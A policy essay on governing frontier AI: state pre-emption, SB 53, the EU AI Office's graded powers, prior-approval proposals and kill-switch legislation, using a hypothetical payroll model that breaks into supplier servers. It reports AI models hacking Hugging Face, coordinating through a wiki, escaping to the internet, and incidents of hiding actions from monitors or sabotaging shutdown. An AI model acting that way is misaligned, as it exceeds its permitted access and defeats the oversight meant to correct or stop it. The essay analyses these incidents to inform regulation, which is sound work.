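The bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce issue emergency orders to suspend or restrict the development or deployment of a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, according to the legislative tracker BillTrack50.

In return, companies would get one set of rules. As introduced, the bill would override state laws that impose new substantive obligations on developers over risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting. States would keep their powers in areas such as consumer protection and the protection of minors. Read broadly, the override would displace most of the rules California, New York and Illinois have made.

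Supporters of pre-emption object to the cost of complying with many states' laws. Londono (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, calls a patchwork of state rules costly, confusing and self-defeating, and wants any federal law to replace it. The objection has some force for incident reports, because a company in an emergency should not have to work out which of three deadlines applies to which definition. It has less force for safety frameworks, because the state laws are so similar that one document could probably satisfy all of them.

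Pre-emption also stops states from correcting a federal mistake. This is a serious loss by the reasoning of disclosure's supporters, who treat early laws as experiments. Illinois tried compulsory audits after California had dropped them, and the federal draft then took up the idea, as IAPP's *A view from DC* observes. If Congress had pre-empted the states in 2025, the draft's sponsors would have had no state audit law to build on.

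Trahan has since moved closer to the states' position. In November 2026 she published an outline under which federal law would set a minimum and stronger state laws would remain in force. The technology industry still wants a single rulebook, and Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) describes how the industry lost fights over pre-emption in the Senate and in Connecticut. SB 53 contains a possible compromise, which lets California accept compliance with a federal reporting rule in place of its own if the federal rule is at least as strict. A company would then file one report, and a weak federal rule would not override a stronger state one.

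### Whether disclosure stops anything

Critics say that a company can disclose a danger and carry on, and under SB 53 they are plainly right. If Northfield were in California, it would have nothing to report when the model entered the supplier's server, because nobody was hurt, the damage was far below a billion dollars and the model had not deceived its developer. It would still have nothing to report when the model entered a second server three weeks later. If Northfield had followed its own framework, the attorney general would have no case under the act either. Even with a full report, the Office of Emergency Services could not order the company to disable anything.

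Defenders reply that regulators need evidence to use stronger powers. An official who wants to restrict a model has to justify the restriction to a court, which is easier with several years of incident reports, a published framework the company failed to follow and auditors who know how to examine the system. Disclosure can also change how companies behave without an order, because customers and insurers read the documents too. Legislatures can also add powers later. The FRONTIER Act would add emergency orders, and a Californian proposal would add a shutdown power.

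In 2024 Anthropic thought third-party testing would eventually become a legal requirement but said it was not obvious what standards would work. It supported SB 53 in 2025. By June 2026 Dario Amodei was writing that it was time "to go beyond transparency" and that government should be able to block or reverse the release of models that fail safety tests, because, he argued, the risks had arrived. The reports filed under SB 53 are unlikely to have influenced this change much, since they are confidential and the first public summary is not due until 2027.

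The reply depends on the government receiving the evidence, and the late amendments to SB 53 seriously weakened the law's reporting requirements. Mission Local reports that the law was not triggered during the first disclosed AI cyberattack in the United States, in the summer of 2026. A law meant to teach legislators about a new danger should collect near misses above all, because they are more common than disasters and do less harm. Ziosi and colleagues accept that California still has to make sure enough information about serious incidents reaches the government. An obvious first step would be to restore the kinds of incidents that legislators cut from the bill in 2025, which would not require giving any official the power to stop a model.

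## The case for a supervisor with graded powers: the EU AI Office

If California restored the kinds of incident it cut from SB 53, Northfield might have to report the break-in, but the officials who read its report still could not make it change anything. Supporters of a supervisor with graded powers want the body that receives the report to be able to act on it. One standing authority would hold every power except prior approval and use the mildest one that works.

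In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite argued that a regulator whose only penalty is drastic will rarely impose it, and that companies know this. If the regulator also has small penalties, it can carry out its threats, so more companies cooperate early. Starting with mild steps also makes sense for AI because officials often don't know how serious a problem is when they first hear of it. Demanding documents, for example, may produce the evidence they need to justify a harsher step or to drop the matter.

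The EU AI Act puts this view into practice through the European Commission and its AI Office. Their powers apply to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it is based, as Stan (2026) explains in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

### What companies must report

Article 55 of the Act covers models with systemic risk, which the European Commission describes as a risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models or others with equivalent impact. A company that provides such a model must test it, assess and reduce the risks from its development, release and use, and protect it against theft. The company must also report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". Separate articles require technical documentation, including a description of the model's architecture.

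The Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The reporting deadlines come from the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Article 55 itself sets no deadline in days. The Code's deadlines run from the moment a company learns that its model played a part in the incident.

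| What happened | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft of model weights | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights | 15 days |

A company gets longer to report a death than a cyberattack, presumably because an attack may still be spreading and it takes longer to work out whether a model contributed to a death. After the first report, the company must update the Office at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and then file a final report within 60 days. Northfield found the break-in on a Monday, so it would have until Saturday to report it if the break-in counted as a serious breach.

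The Code is voluntary, and Meta declined to sign it in 2025. A company that hasn't signed can comply with the Act in some other way, but its only deadline is "without undue delay", and it could argue about what that means.

### From an alert to a request for information

Suppose Northfield sells its model in Europe and trained it with enough computation for the Act to presume that it poses systemic risk. The AI Office might learn of the break-in from Northfield's report, a customer's complaint, or the Act's scientific panel, for which the European Commission has recruited 60 independent experts.

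The European Commission's published text of *Article 90* allows the panel to send the Office a "qualified alert" if the panel "has reason to suspect" that a model "poses concrete identifiable risk at Union level". Suspicion is enough, but the suspected risk must be large. A break-in at a single supplier would hardly qualify. The panel would have to argue that many European companies use the same model and that it could do the same thing to any of their suppliers. According to Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025), the alert must set out the facts and the reasons, and at least a simple majority of the panel's members must vote for it. With 60 members, that means 31 votes, which could be slow to collect in an emergency.

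The Commission does not have to act on an alert, and it can request information without one. Under Article 91, it may ask a company for its safety documentation or any further information "necessary for the purpose of assessing compliance", even if it suspects nothing. It must state the legal basis, the purpose, the deadline and the fines for an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer. In Northfield's case, officials could ask for the logs from the payroll job and any tests of how the model handles passwords. Because Northfield has a broad duty to assess and reduce risk, most questions about the break-in would be relevant to whether it had complied.

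### Testing the model

Northfield replies that it tested the model carefully and cannot explain why the model used the password. The AI Office may then want to run its own tests. Under *Article 92*, it must first consult a board of representatives from the member states. It can then test the model to check compliance if "the information gathered pursuant to Article 91 is insufficient". It can also test a model "to investigate systemic risks at Union level", in particular after an alert from the panel, so an alert can spare officials a long exchange of letters before they see the model.

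The Act mentions access to source code and to an API, the connection that other software uses to reach a model. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets procedural rules, goes much further. It lets the Commission demand the model's weights, access to the computers that host it and every level of access that the company gives its own employees. The Commission may also make the company switch off its logging, which would prevent Northfield from watching the tests and preparing the model for the next round.

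Outside experts may run the tests for the Commission. Before appointing an expert, the Commission must consider whether the expert shares owners, managers or staff with AI companies, and any contracts between them over at least the previous 12 months. Northfield could object to an expert in writing but could not choose one, whereas a company that hires an auditor under California's SB 813 can choose the auditor it pays.

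### Conditions, withdrawal and recall

The testers see the model search for passwords in six of 200 runs. Article 93 lets the Commission request measures from Northfield "where necessary and appropriate". The Commission can ask the company to reduce the risk only after its evaluation of the model has raised "serious and substantiated concern of a systemic risk at Union level".

Northfield can also propose its own conditions. In what the Act calls a structured dialogue, the company might offer limits on passwords and customers, along with regular monitoring data. The Commission can make those commitments binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. This gives the company some say over the conditions and gives officials commitments they can enforce without a long dispute over the evidence.

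Three weeks later the model enters a second server. The Commission may now request that Northfield restrict the model's availability on the market, withdraw it or recall it. A restriction might stop sales to new customers, while a withdrawal would stop all further supply. For AI systems, the Act defines a recall to include taking one out of service or disabling its use. Applied to Northfield's model, a recall would cover the running copies that European customers already have.

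Article 93 does not require the Commission to carry out an evaluation before requesting any of these measures, even a recall, which is harsher than a request to reduce risk. Read literally, "necessary and appropriate" is the only test for a recall. The Commission would still be unwise to skip the milder steps, because EU courts apply a general principle of proportionality and could ask whether a less severe measure would have worked. The grading of the EU's powers depends on that principle at least as much as on the order of the articles.

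Article 93 lets the Commission "request" a recall, but the Commission cannot shut a model down itself. If Northfield ignored the request, the Commission's main remedy would be a fine.

### The company's rights and the size of the fine

The protections in Article 94 of the AI Act come from the EU's 2019 regulation on market surveillance, which covers ordinary products. Under Article 18 of that regulation, the authority must give the exact grounds for a measure, tell the company how to challenge it and normally allow at least ten working days for a reply before acting. If the matter is too urgent to wait, the authority may act first and hear the company afterwards. The Act's explanatory text, which Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94* reproduces, describes these rights as a safeguard for cases where the Act's own procedures leave a gap.

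Under Article 101, the Commission may fine a company that "intentionally or negligently" breaks the Act's rules, fails to answer a request or answers it misleadingly, refuses access to a model, or fails to carry out a measure under Article 93. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of the company's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the €15 million limit applies to companies with turnover below €500 million. A company with turnover of €50 billion could face a fine of up to €1.5 billion.

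Before fining Northfield, the Commission would have to send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply of up to 50 pages. Northfield would also have a right to see the file, with some limits to protect other companies' secrets. The Court of Justice of the European Union could then cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

A fine of this size would worry most companies, but a developer might accept it if the model earned far more than 3 per cent of turnover. Article 101 refers in passing to periodic penalty payments, which could add up for as long as a company refused to comply, but it sets no rate for them.

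### August to December 2026

On 31 July, two days before the powers took effect, the Commission was in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic about hacking by their models, including the breach of Hugging Face, according to Foo in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55. Mätzler's firm represents AI companies in the EU and had found the Office very cooperative until then. The Office also opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build products on other developers' models, and it appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing.

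Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, described the requests in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission wanted to know how developers stop people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, how they respond to outside safety advice, and how they monitor a model after release. Virkkunen confirmed that some developers of the most advanced models had received requests but did not name them. The Commission had left out some companies because it was already in close contact with them. Separately, the Office asked more than 30 companies about copyright.

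According to Euractiv, if a company does not answer a request, the Commission can send a second one, and the company risks a fine if it ignores that too. Article 101 does not distinguish between first and second requests and seems to allow a fine after the first refusal.

In September the Commission began to talk about its stronger powers. On 11 September its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told reporters that it could restrict, withdraw "or even recall" models in extreme cases (Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). Four days earlier, the Commission had confirmed that OpenAI had filed an incident report about agents that used a wiki in the Austrian city of Graz as a message board. OpenAI's leaders reportedly knew about the episode weeks before the company publicly confirmed it. Regnier would not say when the report arrived, so outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI reported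 "without undue delay".

By 9 October the Commission had demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic about attacks by their systems, according to dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, reports that the AI Office had first read the companies' voluntary disclosures and judged them insufficient. Supporters of graded powers can cite this as the system working as intended, whereas an American testing institute in the same position could only have asked the companies again.

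The Commission asked more questions in November, which are listed in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), published by the campaigning nonprofit Future of Life Institute. The Commission wanted to know how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU and how the companies had since changed their safety practices. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

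The next step may be a formal case. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that the Commission is preparing to investigate OpenAI and Anthropic and could start in December or January. A spokesperson replied that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the answers. Four months after its powers began, the Commission had therefore used only the mildest of them against either company.

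### Thirty-six people

The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when the powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). They may have to assess several developers at once, each of which has far more engineers and computing power and releases new models every few months.

Civil society groups including The Future Society and Pour Demain made a related complaint in an open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk summarises. They pointed out that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves. They urged the EU to build the capacity to check claims about matters such as evaluation results and how much computation a company uses. They also asked the Commission to follow its information requests with evaluations and, if necessary, removal from the market and fines.

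The Commission can supplement its staff by appointing outside experts and drawing on the scientific panel and the new adviser. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra by 10 September. This helps, particularly with cyberattacks. But many of the people who know how to examine a frontier model have recently worked for the companies that make them, so the stricter the Commission is about independence, the fewer experts it can appoint.

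ENISA's tests also offer some evidence on whether compulsory powers make a difference. In late May, Commission officials planned to travel to San Francisco to request EU access to Anthropic's Mythos model, according to Bloomberg's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026). By September ENISA had a Mythos model to test. The Commission had sent only requests for information by December, so ENISA presumably got its access by agreement. The new powers may have made Anthropic and OpenAI more willing to give access, but the timing alone does not prove it.

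### Whether the Office can act fast enough

The hacks that prompted the October requests became public in July, and the Commission was still reading the answers in December. Northfield's model got into a second server in only three weeks. A supervisor that takes five months to move beyond written questions could easily have acted too late to prevent that.

The Commission can fairly answer that it had no enforcement powers until August and that a graded system is meant to start with questions. It has also rejected the idea that the Act is weak. Regnier said in September that the Act was "fully enforced" and "not just a set of rules on paper anymore".

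The procedural rules also allow the Commission to order interim measures before it opens a formal case, including "preventing a general-purpose AI model from being made available on the market". The matter must be urgent because of a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. The Commission must also make a "prima facie finding of an infringement", meaning the company appears at first sight to have broken the Act.

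That last condition would matter if Northfield had followed the rules and its model had proved dangerous anyway. Officials would probably argue that two break-ins in three weeks show a failure to reduce risk under Article 55, and they might well persuade a court. The company could also challenge the power to order interim measures, because the Act's own articles on supervising general-purpose models don't mention them. They appear only in procedural rules that the Commission adopted later. A company that stood to lose its European sales overnight would have good reason to bring that challenge.

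### Models that a company keeps to itself

Critics have a stronger case when they say that the Office has little power over unreleased models. The Act does not apply to "research, testing and development" of models that are not yet on the market or in service, as the regulatory news service MLex (2026) explains. This exemption does not cover real-world testing, but it is unclear how the Act treats a model that escapes from a test environment and affects real systems. Such an escape might count as real-world testing, but the Act defines that as trying out a system for its intended purpose, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic intended its model to attack other organisations.

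Officials are considering another route. According to Stanciuc, people familiar with the planned investigations told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Article 55 supports this reading because it covers risks that stem from a model's development as well as from its release and use. One of the Act's recitals, which explain the law but are not binding, also supports the Commission. It allows companies to use some models purely internally without meeting the Act's duties, but models with systemic risk should always meet the relevant ones. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a model's life starts with its main training run.

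The lawyers who doubt this reading also have a good argument. The research exemption is in the binding article that sets the Act's scope, and a court would normally give that article more weight than a recital or the Commission's guidelines. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reported in October that lawyers were contesting the Act's reach. A formal case against either company would probably depend on this question.

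Winning that case would give the Commission only some of the powers it needs. It could fine a company for assessing the risks of an internal model badly, and because the maximum fine depends on worldwide turnover, the fine could be large even if the model earned nothing. The Commission might also be able to request measures to reduce the risk. But restriction, withdrawal and recall all apply to a product on the market. If Northfield kept its next model for its own engineers, there would be no product to withdraw, and if it sold nothing in Europe, the Commission would have no practical power over the company.

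MLex reported in September that lawmakers and legal experts were asking whether the EU should update the Act to cover models still in testing. Any amendment could take a long time. The Act took more than three years to go from the Commission's proposal in April 2021 to entry into force in August 2024.

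## The case for approval before training or release

Most of the powers described so far apply once a company has a product on sale. Supporters of prior approval want officials to decide earlier, so that a company would need an authority's agreement before training a frontier model, using it in-house or releasing it.

### Harm that no order can reverse

A regulator can make Northfield withdraw its payroll model, and the supplier can rebuild its server. But suppose Northfield published the weights of a model that could help somebody make a pathogen. Anyone could download a copy, and only people willing to obey a recall would delete theirs. Much the same would be true if thieves copied the weights from Northfield's computers. To prevent this kind of harm, officials have to act before the copies get out.

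A check at release can also come too late because a model can do damage while its developer is still training or testing it. According to Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier*, OpenAI trained models for months while they had access to what amounted to a shared message board, and discovered this only after its models had hacked Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test. In September 2026, an internal OpenAI model exploited a network misconfiguration to get limited internet access, and OpenAI paused some training while it strengthened its safeguards (Lorica, 2026, *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*). Neither incident depended on a release, so a rule that covered only releases would not have applied.

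Approval before training comes too early for officials to test the model. Officials could still inspect the network, the protection of the weights and the plans for monitoring, and a good inspection might have caught OpenAI's misconfiguration. But they could not find out what the finished model would be able to do. Anyone who accepts the argument for approval should therefore also support a second check before internal use and probably a third before release.

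### Amodei's plan of November 2026

In September, Dario Amodei argued that companies must slow the improvement of their models "so that risk prevention has time to keep up" (Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*). On 30 November, he rejected a general stop or pause as "both infeasible and undesirable" and instead proposed five principles for legislation (Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). They would apply only to companies at or near the frontier (Parekh (2026), in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*).

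If Northfield were such a company and wanted to train a successor to its payroll model, it would first have to complete a risk assessment. The assessment would cover security, monitoring and alignment (whether the model behaves as its developers intend). Northfield would need another assessment before its engineers began using the model. It would also have to disclose serious incidents publicly.

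A government agency, or an outside organisation licensed by the government, would then test the model. Amodei had already called in June for compulsory tests of four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research (Axios, *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, 2026). Testing under Trump's executive order covers only cyberattacks. Auditors would also stage cyberattacks on the company to test how well it protects its model weights (Deutscher, *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic’s internal safety efforts*, 2026).

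Other evaluators would work inside Northfield with "employee-like access", much as bank supervisors work inside banks. They would check whether the company's safety practices were adequate and whether it followed them. Anthropic has begun giving researchers from METR this kind of access.

Under Amodei's proposal, the government could block a release, a training run or internal use that presented "an unacceptable risk to the public". Amodei wants a "well-defined administrative process" for these decisions so that officials can't make them arbitrarily or in secret. Lifland (2026) quotes this passage in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. Lifland, who works at the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, supports the power but doubts that any process can avoid contested judgment calls while the science of risk assessment is so weak.

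As described, this power is a veto. Northfield could start training unless an official said no, so the training would go ahead if the agency were too slow or short of staff to respond. Under a licence, Northfield would have to wait for an answer.

Amodei's fifth principle is stricter. It would stop companies from training or deploying a model past a set capability threshold unless they had made "corresponding improvements in safety and security" (quoted in Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published a similar idea a few hours after Amodei's essay. They wrote that progress past each threshold "should require demonstrating that sufficient safeguards are in place", which puts the burden of proof on the company. Neither proposal specifies where the thresholds should be or how much safety is enough.

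### A wait before one model helps build the next

The fourth principle deals with recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design more capable successors with little or no human input. Amodei describes a spectrum that starts with work companies have given models for years, filtering training data and speeding up the calculations on their chips. At the far end, a model would build its successor, and that successor the next, without human intervention or understanding. Amodei thinks that AI can't yet do this but may be able to soon, and that any company that allowed it would be acting dangerously.

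Under the proposed law, a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a new model "with significantly greater capabilities" to improve future frontier models. A qualified agency could extend the wait substantially. This would give evaluators time to find problems before the company used the model to develop its successor. But the company would not need approval to proceed once the wait ended. It could use the model whatever the evaluators had found, unless the agency extended the wait or used its veto.

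As an experiment, Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version, during which a new model may still do safety and security work. It has also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei considers six weeks "very substantial" when American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

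Lifland estimates that Anthropic's 14-day wait, if kept, would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, whereas the six-week training delay would postpone it by only two or three days because other research would continue. A legal wait of 60 to 90 days would postpone it by about two months, and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. These are medians from a forecasting model with wide uncertainty. The figures for the legal wait also assume that it starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement. A company that upgraded its model in steps too small to count as "significantly greater" could avoid much of the wait.

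### California, the Senate and China

California's proposal comes from a November 2026 report that also recommends an emergency shutdown power. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) summarises it. US Senators Josh Hawley (Republican, Missouri) and Richard Blumenthal (Democrat, Connecticut) introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. China's checks are already in force.

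| Scheme | What it controls | Who decides | On what test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's veto | Training, internal use and release of frontier models | The federal government | Unacceptable risk to the public |
| California's cap | Development and use of recursive self-improvement | The state | Its stated purpose is to reduce the risk of catastrophic harm |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Release of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | The Department of Energy | Whether the developer has taken part in the testing programme |
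| China's pre-release checks | Public services that could sway opinion | The Cyberspace Administration | Mainly whether the service's answers are acceptable |

California's cap would restrict recursive self-improvement, so a company could still train a powerful model without permission if people did enough of the work. The governor's office describes recursive self-improvement as a scenario in which a model "can design its own successor without human input". If legislators copied that wording into a statute, a company might avoid the cap by having one engineer sign off on the design. Legislators would need to specify how much human input is enough to avoid the cap, and at what level of risk the state could impose it.

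The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would require testing more than approval. Developers would have to join a Department of Energy programme of classified and adversarial tests, and hand over code, training data and model weights on request. A company that released a model without complying would face a penalty of at least $1 million a day. But the bill sets no standard that a model must pass, so a company could take part and then release a model that did badly. The ban on releasing a model without complying covers access by outsiders, not internal use. The department would have about a year to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, which might include a standard for models to pass.

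In China, the company assesses its own service and files the results with the authorities, who can run their own tests. Technical requirements issued by the country's cybersecurity standards committee in 2024 called for a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, beginning with content that offends "core socialist values". At least 90 per cent of a sample of answers had to be acceptable. Northfield's model might do well on such a test, since its answers to political questions would not show how it treats stored passwords. The Cyberspace Administration had registered 302 generative AI services by the end of 2024, which shows that a government can run approval before release on a large scale. It is weaker evidence that officials could judge whether a frontier model is safe, which is much harder.

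### Defining recursive self-improvement

Lorica, who writes a newsletter on AI and is cautious about new regulation, doubts that anyone could enforce a ban on recursive self-improvement. The ban would have to specify whether it covers engineers who use a coding agent to improve their training software, and whether it matters if the agent also runs the experiments and picks the best results. Amodei wrote in his June 2026 essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, that models already write most of the code at major AI companies. A broad definition would therefore stop ordinary work, but narrowing it might leave the ban with no effect.

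This is a good objection to a flat ban but a weaker one to a waiting period, which an inspector could check by comparing the date a model finished training with the date it first worked on its successor. Someone would still have to decide which models are "significantly" more capable and which work improves capabilities. For example, a tool that finds errors in training code may make the next model both safer and stronger. Lifland favours capping the computing power that companies use for AI research, which would give officials a quantity to measure.

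Lorica finds it more practical to require an evaluation before a company uses an internal model to develop its successor. However, Lorica asks who would set the criteria and doubts that the company's own assessment would be enough. Other proposals would first require three to nine months of public use. Lorica is less convinced by these because public use may not reveal what a model would do with access to a company's research tools and training systems. For example, customers who use Northfield's model for payroll would never give it a chance to alter its own training.

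### Whether approval protects the leading companies

David Sacks called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a large company was asking for rules that would protect it from competitors. The suspicion is reasonable. Anthropic had gone public less than two weeks before the essay appeared, and *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind called for strict limits on the same day. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) had already objected to the September essay, arguing that Amodei proposed to set the pace of a race his own company was winning.

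But parts of the plan don't fit the charge well. Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum that states can add to, and says that compliance should not protect a company from being sued (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). A company trying to protect itself would normally ask for the opposite on both points. The waiting period would also hurt the company with the strongest model most, since its rivals could keep using weaker ones.

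The charge that approval favours the leading companies is stronger for training. Small companies far from the frontier would be exempt, but a newcomer would face the full set of assessments and audits just as it began to threaten the leaders, which would already have the staff to handle them. Subsidised testing and fixed deadlines for decisions would reduce this advantage. Karpf worries about an industry that polices itself, which is a reason to give the decision to a public body and keep the companies out of it.

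### Delay, and rivals abroad

A model waiting for approval can't help anyone, including the hospitals and security teams that might use it to protect people. Legislators can limit the delay by giving the agency a deadline, but then a model may go ahead unchecked if the agency misses it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found this weakness in a proposed framework under which CAISI would have to test models before release. CAISI could not block a model, and developers could release one if the tests ran late, so the strength of the requirement would depend on the agency's staffing. The institute also pointed out that there are only about five frontier laboratories. A government team could plausibly keep up with that many, though the EU has 36 evaluators, which suggests that governments have not yet hired enough.

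Competition with China is the hardest objection for Amodei to answer, because he insists that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He says American laboratories are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead. If Lifland's estimate is right, the legal wait would use up about two of those months, which would be manageable if the lead is twelve months but uncomfortable if it is six. Amodei would protect the lead with tighter export controls, and he also favours coordination with China on safety. The White House has already arranged an incident hotline with Beijing.

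Lifland thinks this greatly underestimates the time required, and that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far more than the American lead allows. Lifland therefore argues that the United States should pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate a slowdown with China. China's existing checks would help little in the meantime because they do not cover in-house development.

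## The case for an emergency shutdown power

Prior approval delays every frontier model to catch the few that are dangerous. Supporters of an emergency shutdown power would let most systems run freely, but would let an official stop one within hours if its developer will not.

A developer might refuse to shut down a system because it would lose revenue, or because its engineers thought officials had misread the evidence. It might also be hard to reach. The campaign group ControlAI argues in *An AI 'Kill Switch'* that a company noticing a serious problem in a rival's system could need hours or days to find the right people there and persuade them to act.

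Two OpenAI models carried out 17,600 hacking actions in the breach of Hugging Face between 9 and 13 July 2026, according to a California Assembly analysis. That is roughly 3,500 a day, so stopping the models even one day sooner could have prevented thousands of actions. But the intrusion went on for several days before Hugging Face detected it, and officials can only order a shutdown once they know about the problem.

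The American government can already improvise a shutdown. In June 2026 its export controls effectively shut down Anthropic's two newest models worldwide. *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) presents the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein's objection that no coherent legal framework governs when officials may do this. A statute granting a shutdown power could therefore also limit when officials may use it.

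### From SB 1047 to the order of September 2026

People use "kill switch" to mean either a shutdown capability, the developer's technical means of stopping its own system, or an official's authority to make the developer use it. California's legislature tried to require the capability in 2024 with SB 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. Before starting to train a covered model, a developer would have needed the means to "promptly enact a full shutdown."

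The bill would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million in computing power to train. It would have required developers to be able to shut down the copies they controlled, but not other copies. A California Assembly document assured open-source programmers that the models they downloaded would not contain "an immutable kill switch". The bill would also have created a Board of Frontier Models to oversee developers. No official could have ordered a shutdown directly, though the attorney general could have asked a court for one.

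According to another California Assembly analysis, Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 but agreed with its author that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur". Two years later, after the summer's hacks, he issued a new order on AI safety. *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026) describes the order as reviving parts of the vetoed bill.

California's *Executive Order N-9-26*, signed on 18 September, gave the state's Government Operations Agency until 16 November to advise on whether a kill switch was feasible and would work. It did not require any company to build one. An independent verification organisation, the kind of auditor that SB 813 created, would check the switch "on an ongoing basis". The agency also had to consider placing these auditors inside the laboratories and widening SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident to cover more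 losses of control.

Newsom also told the agency to finish its criteria for the auditors by May 2027, eight months before SB 813 required them. Even on that timetable, if a kill-switch law passed in early 2027, there would be no officially recognised auditors to check the switches for the first few months.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Congressmen Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced H.R. 9917 on 23 July 2026. The bill would require a shutdown capability and authorize an official to order its use.

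The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) covers a system if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at American cloud prices. The company, counting its affiliates, must also have earned at least $500 million from that technology in the previous calendar year and must offer it to others through a hosted service or something similar. The company need not have trained the model itself, so a software company that earned $500 million from a coding tool built on someone else's model could qualify.

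As the price of computing falls, developers can do more training before they reach the bill's $100 million threshold, whereas the EU's threshold is a fixed number of operations. The Secretary of Homeland Security would have to update both of the bill's definitions within 90 days of the bill becoming law and every year after that.

Each covered company would have to be able to stop its model from running, cut off all users, suspend a particular account or shut the system down. The Secretary would also have to consider requiring milder measures, such as slowing the model, disabling one of its abilities or moving customers to an earlier version. These rules would be due within 90 days and the department's voluntary standards for shutting systems down within 180, so companies might have to build the capability before they had official guidance.

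The bill lists four kinds of "covered incident":

- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut a system down;
- conduct that the developer or operator did not intend and that kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million of economic damage;
- a system hiding a capability, intention or action from whatever monitors it or shuts it down;
- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

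A company would have 15 days to report an incident after becoming aware of it, as under SB 53. That deadline is long for a power that supporters want officials to use within hours. The Secretary could subpoena documents and testimony sooner, but would first need some reason to do so.

Once the Secretary determines that a covered incident has occurred, the bill allows the Secretary to order action "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident. The Secretary must consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence but does not need their agreement. The company must preserve the model's weights and operating records, warn users where practicable and confirm that it has obeyed. Officials then verify its compliance through an audit, inspection or other technical review.

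The maximum penalty is $2 million for each day of an ordinary violation and $20 million for each day that a company defies an emergency order. Twenty million dollars is about two weeks' revenue for a company that takes in $500 million a year, but less than four hours' revenue for one that takes in $50 billion, which might decide to pay rather than comply. The Secretary could also refer the case to the Attorney General, who could seek a court order. The largest companies would probably fear a court order more than the penalty, because a court can punish people who disobey it.

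### Tests that go wrong and models kept in-house

None of the four incidents counts if it happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its faults. The exclusion is sensible for ordinary tests, because developers would soon stop looking for bad behaviour if provoking it risked a shutdown.

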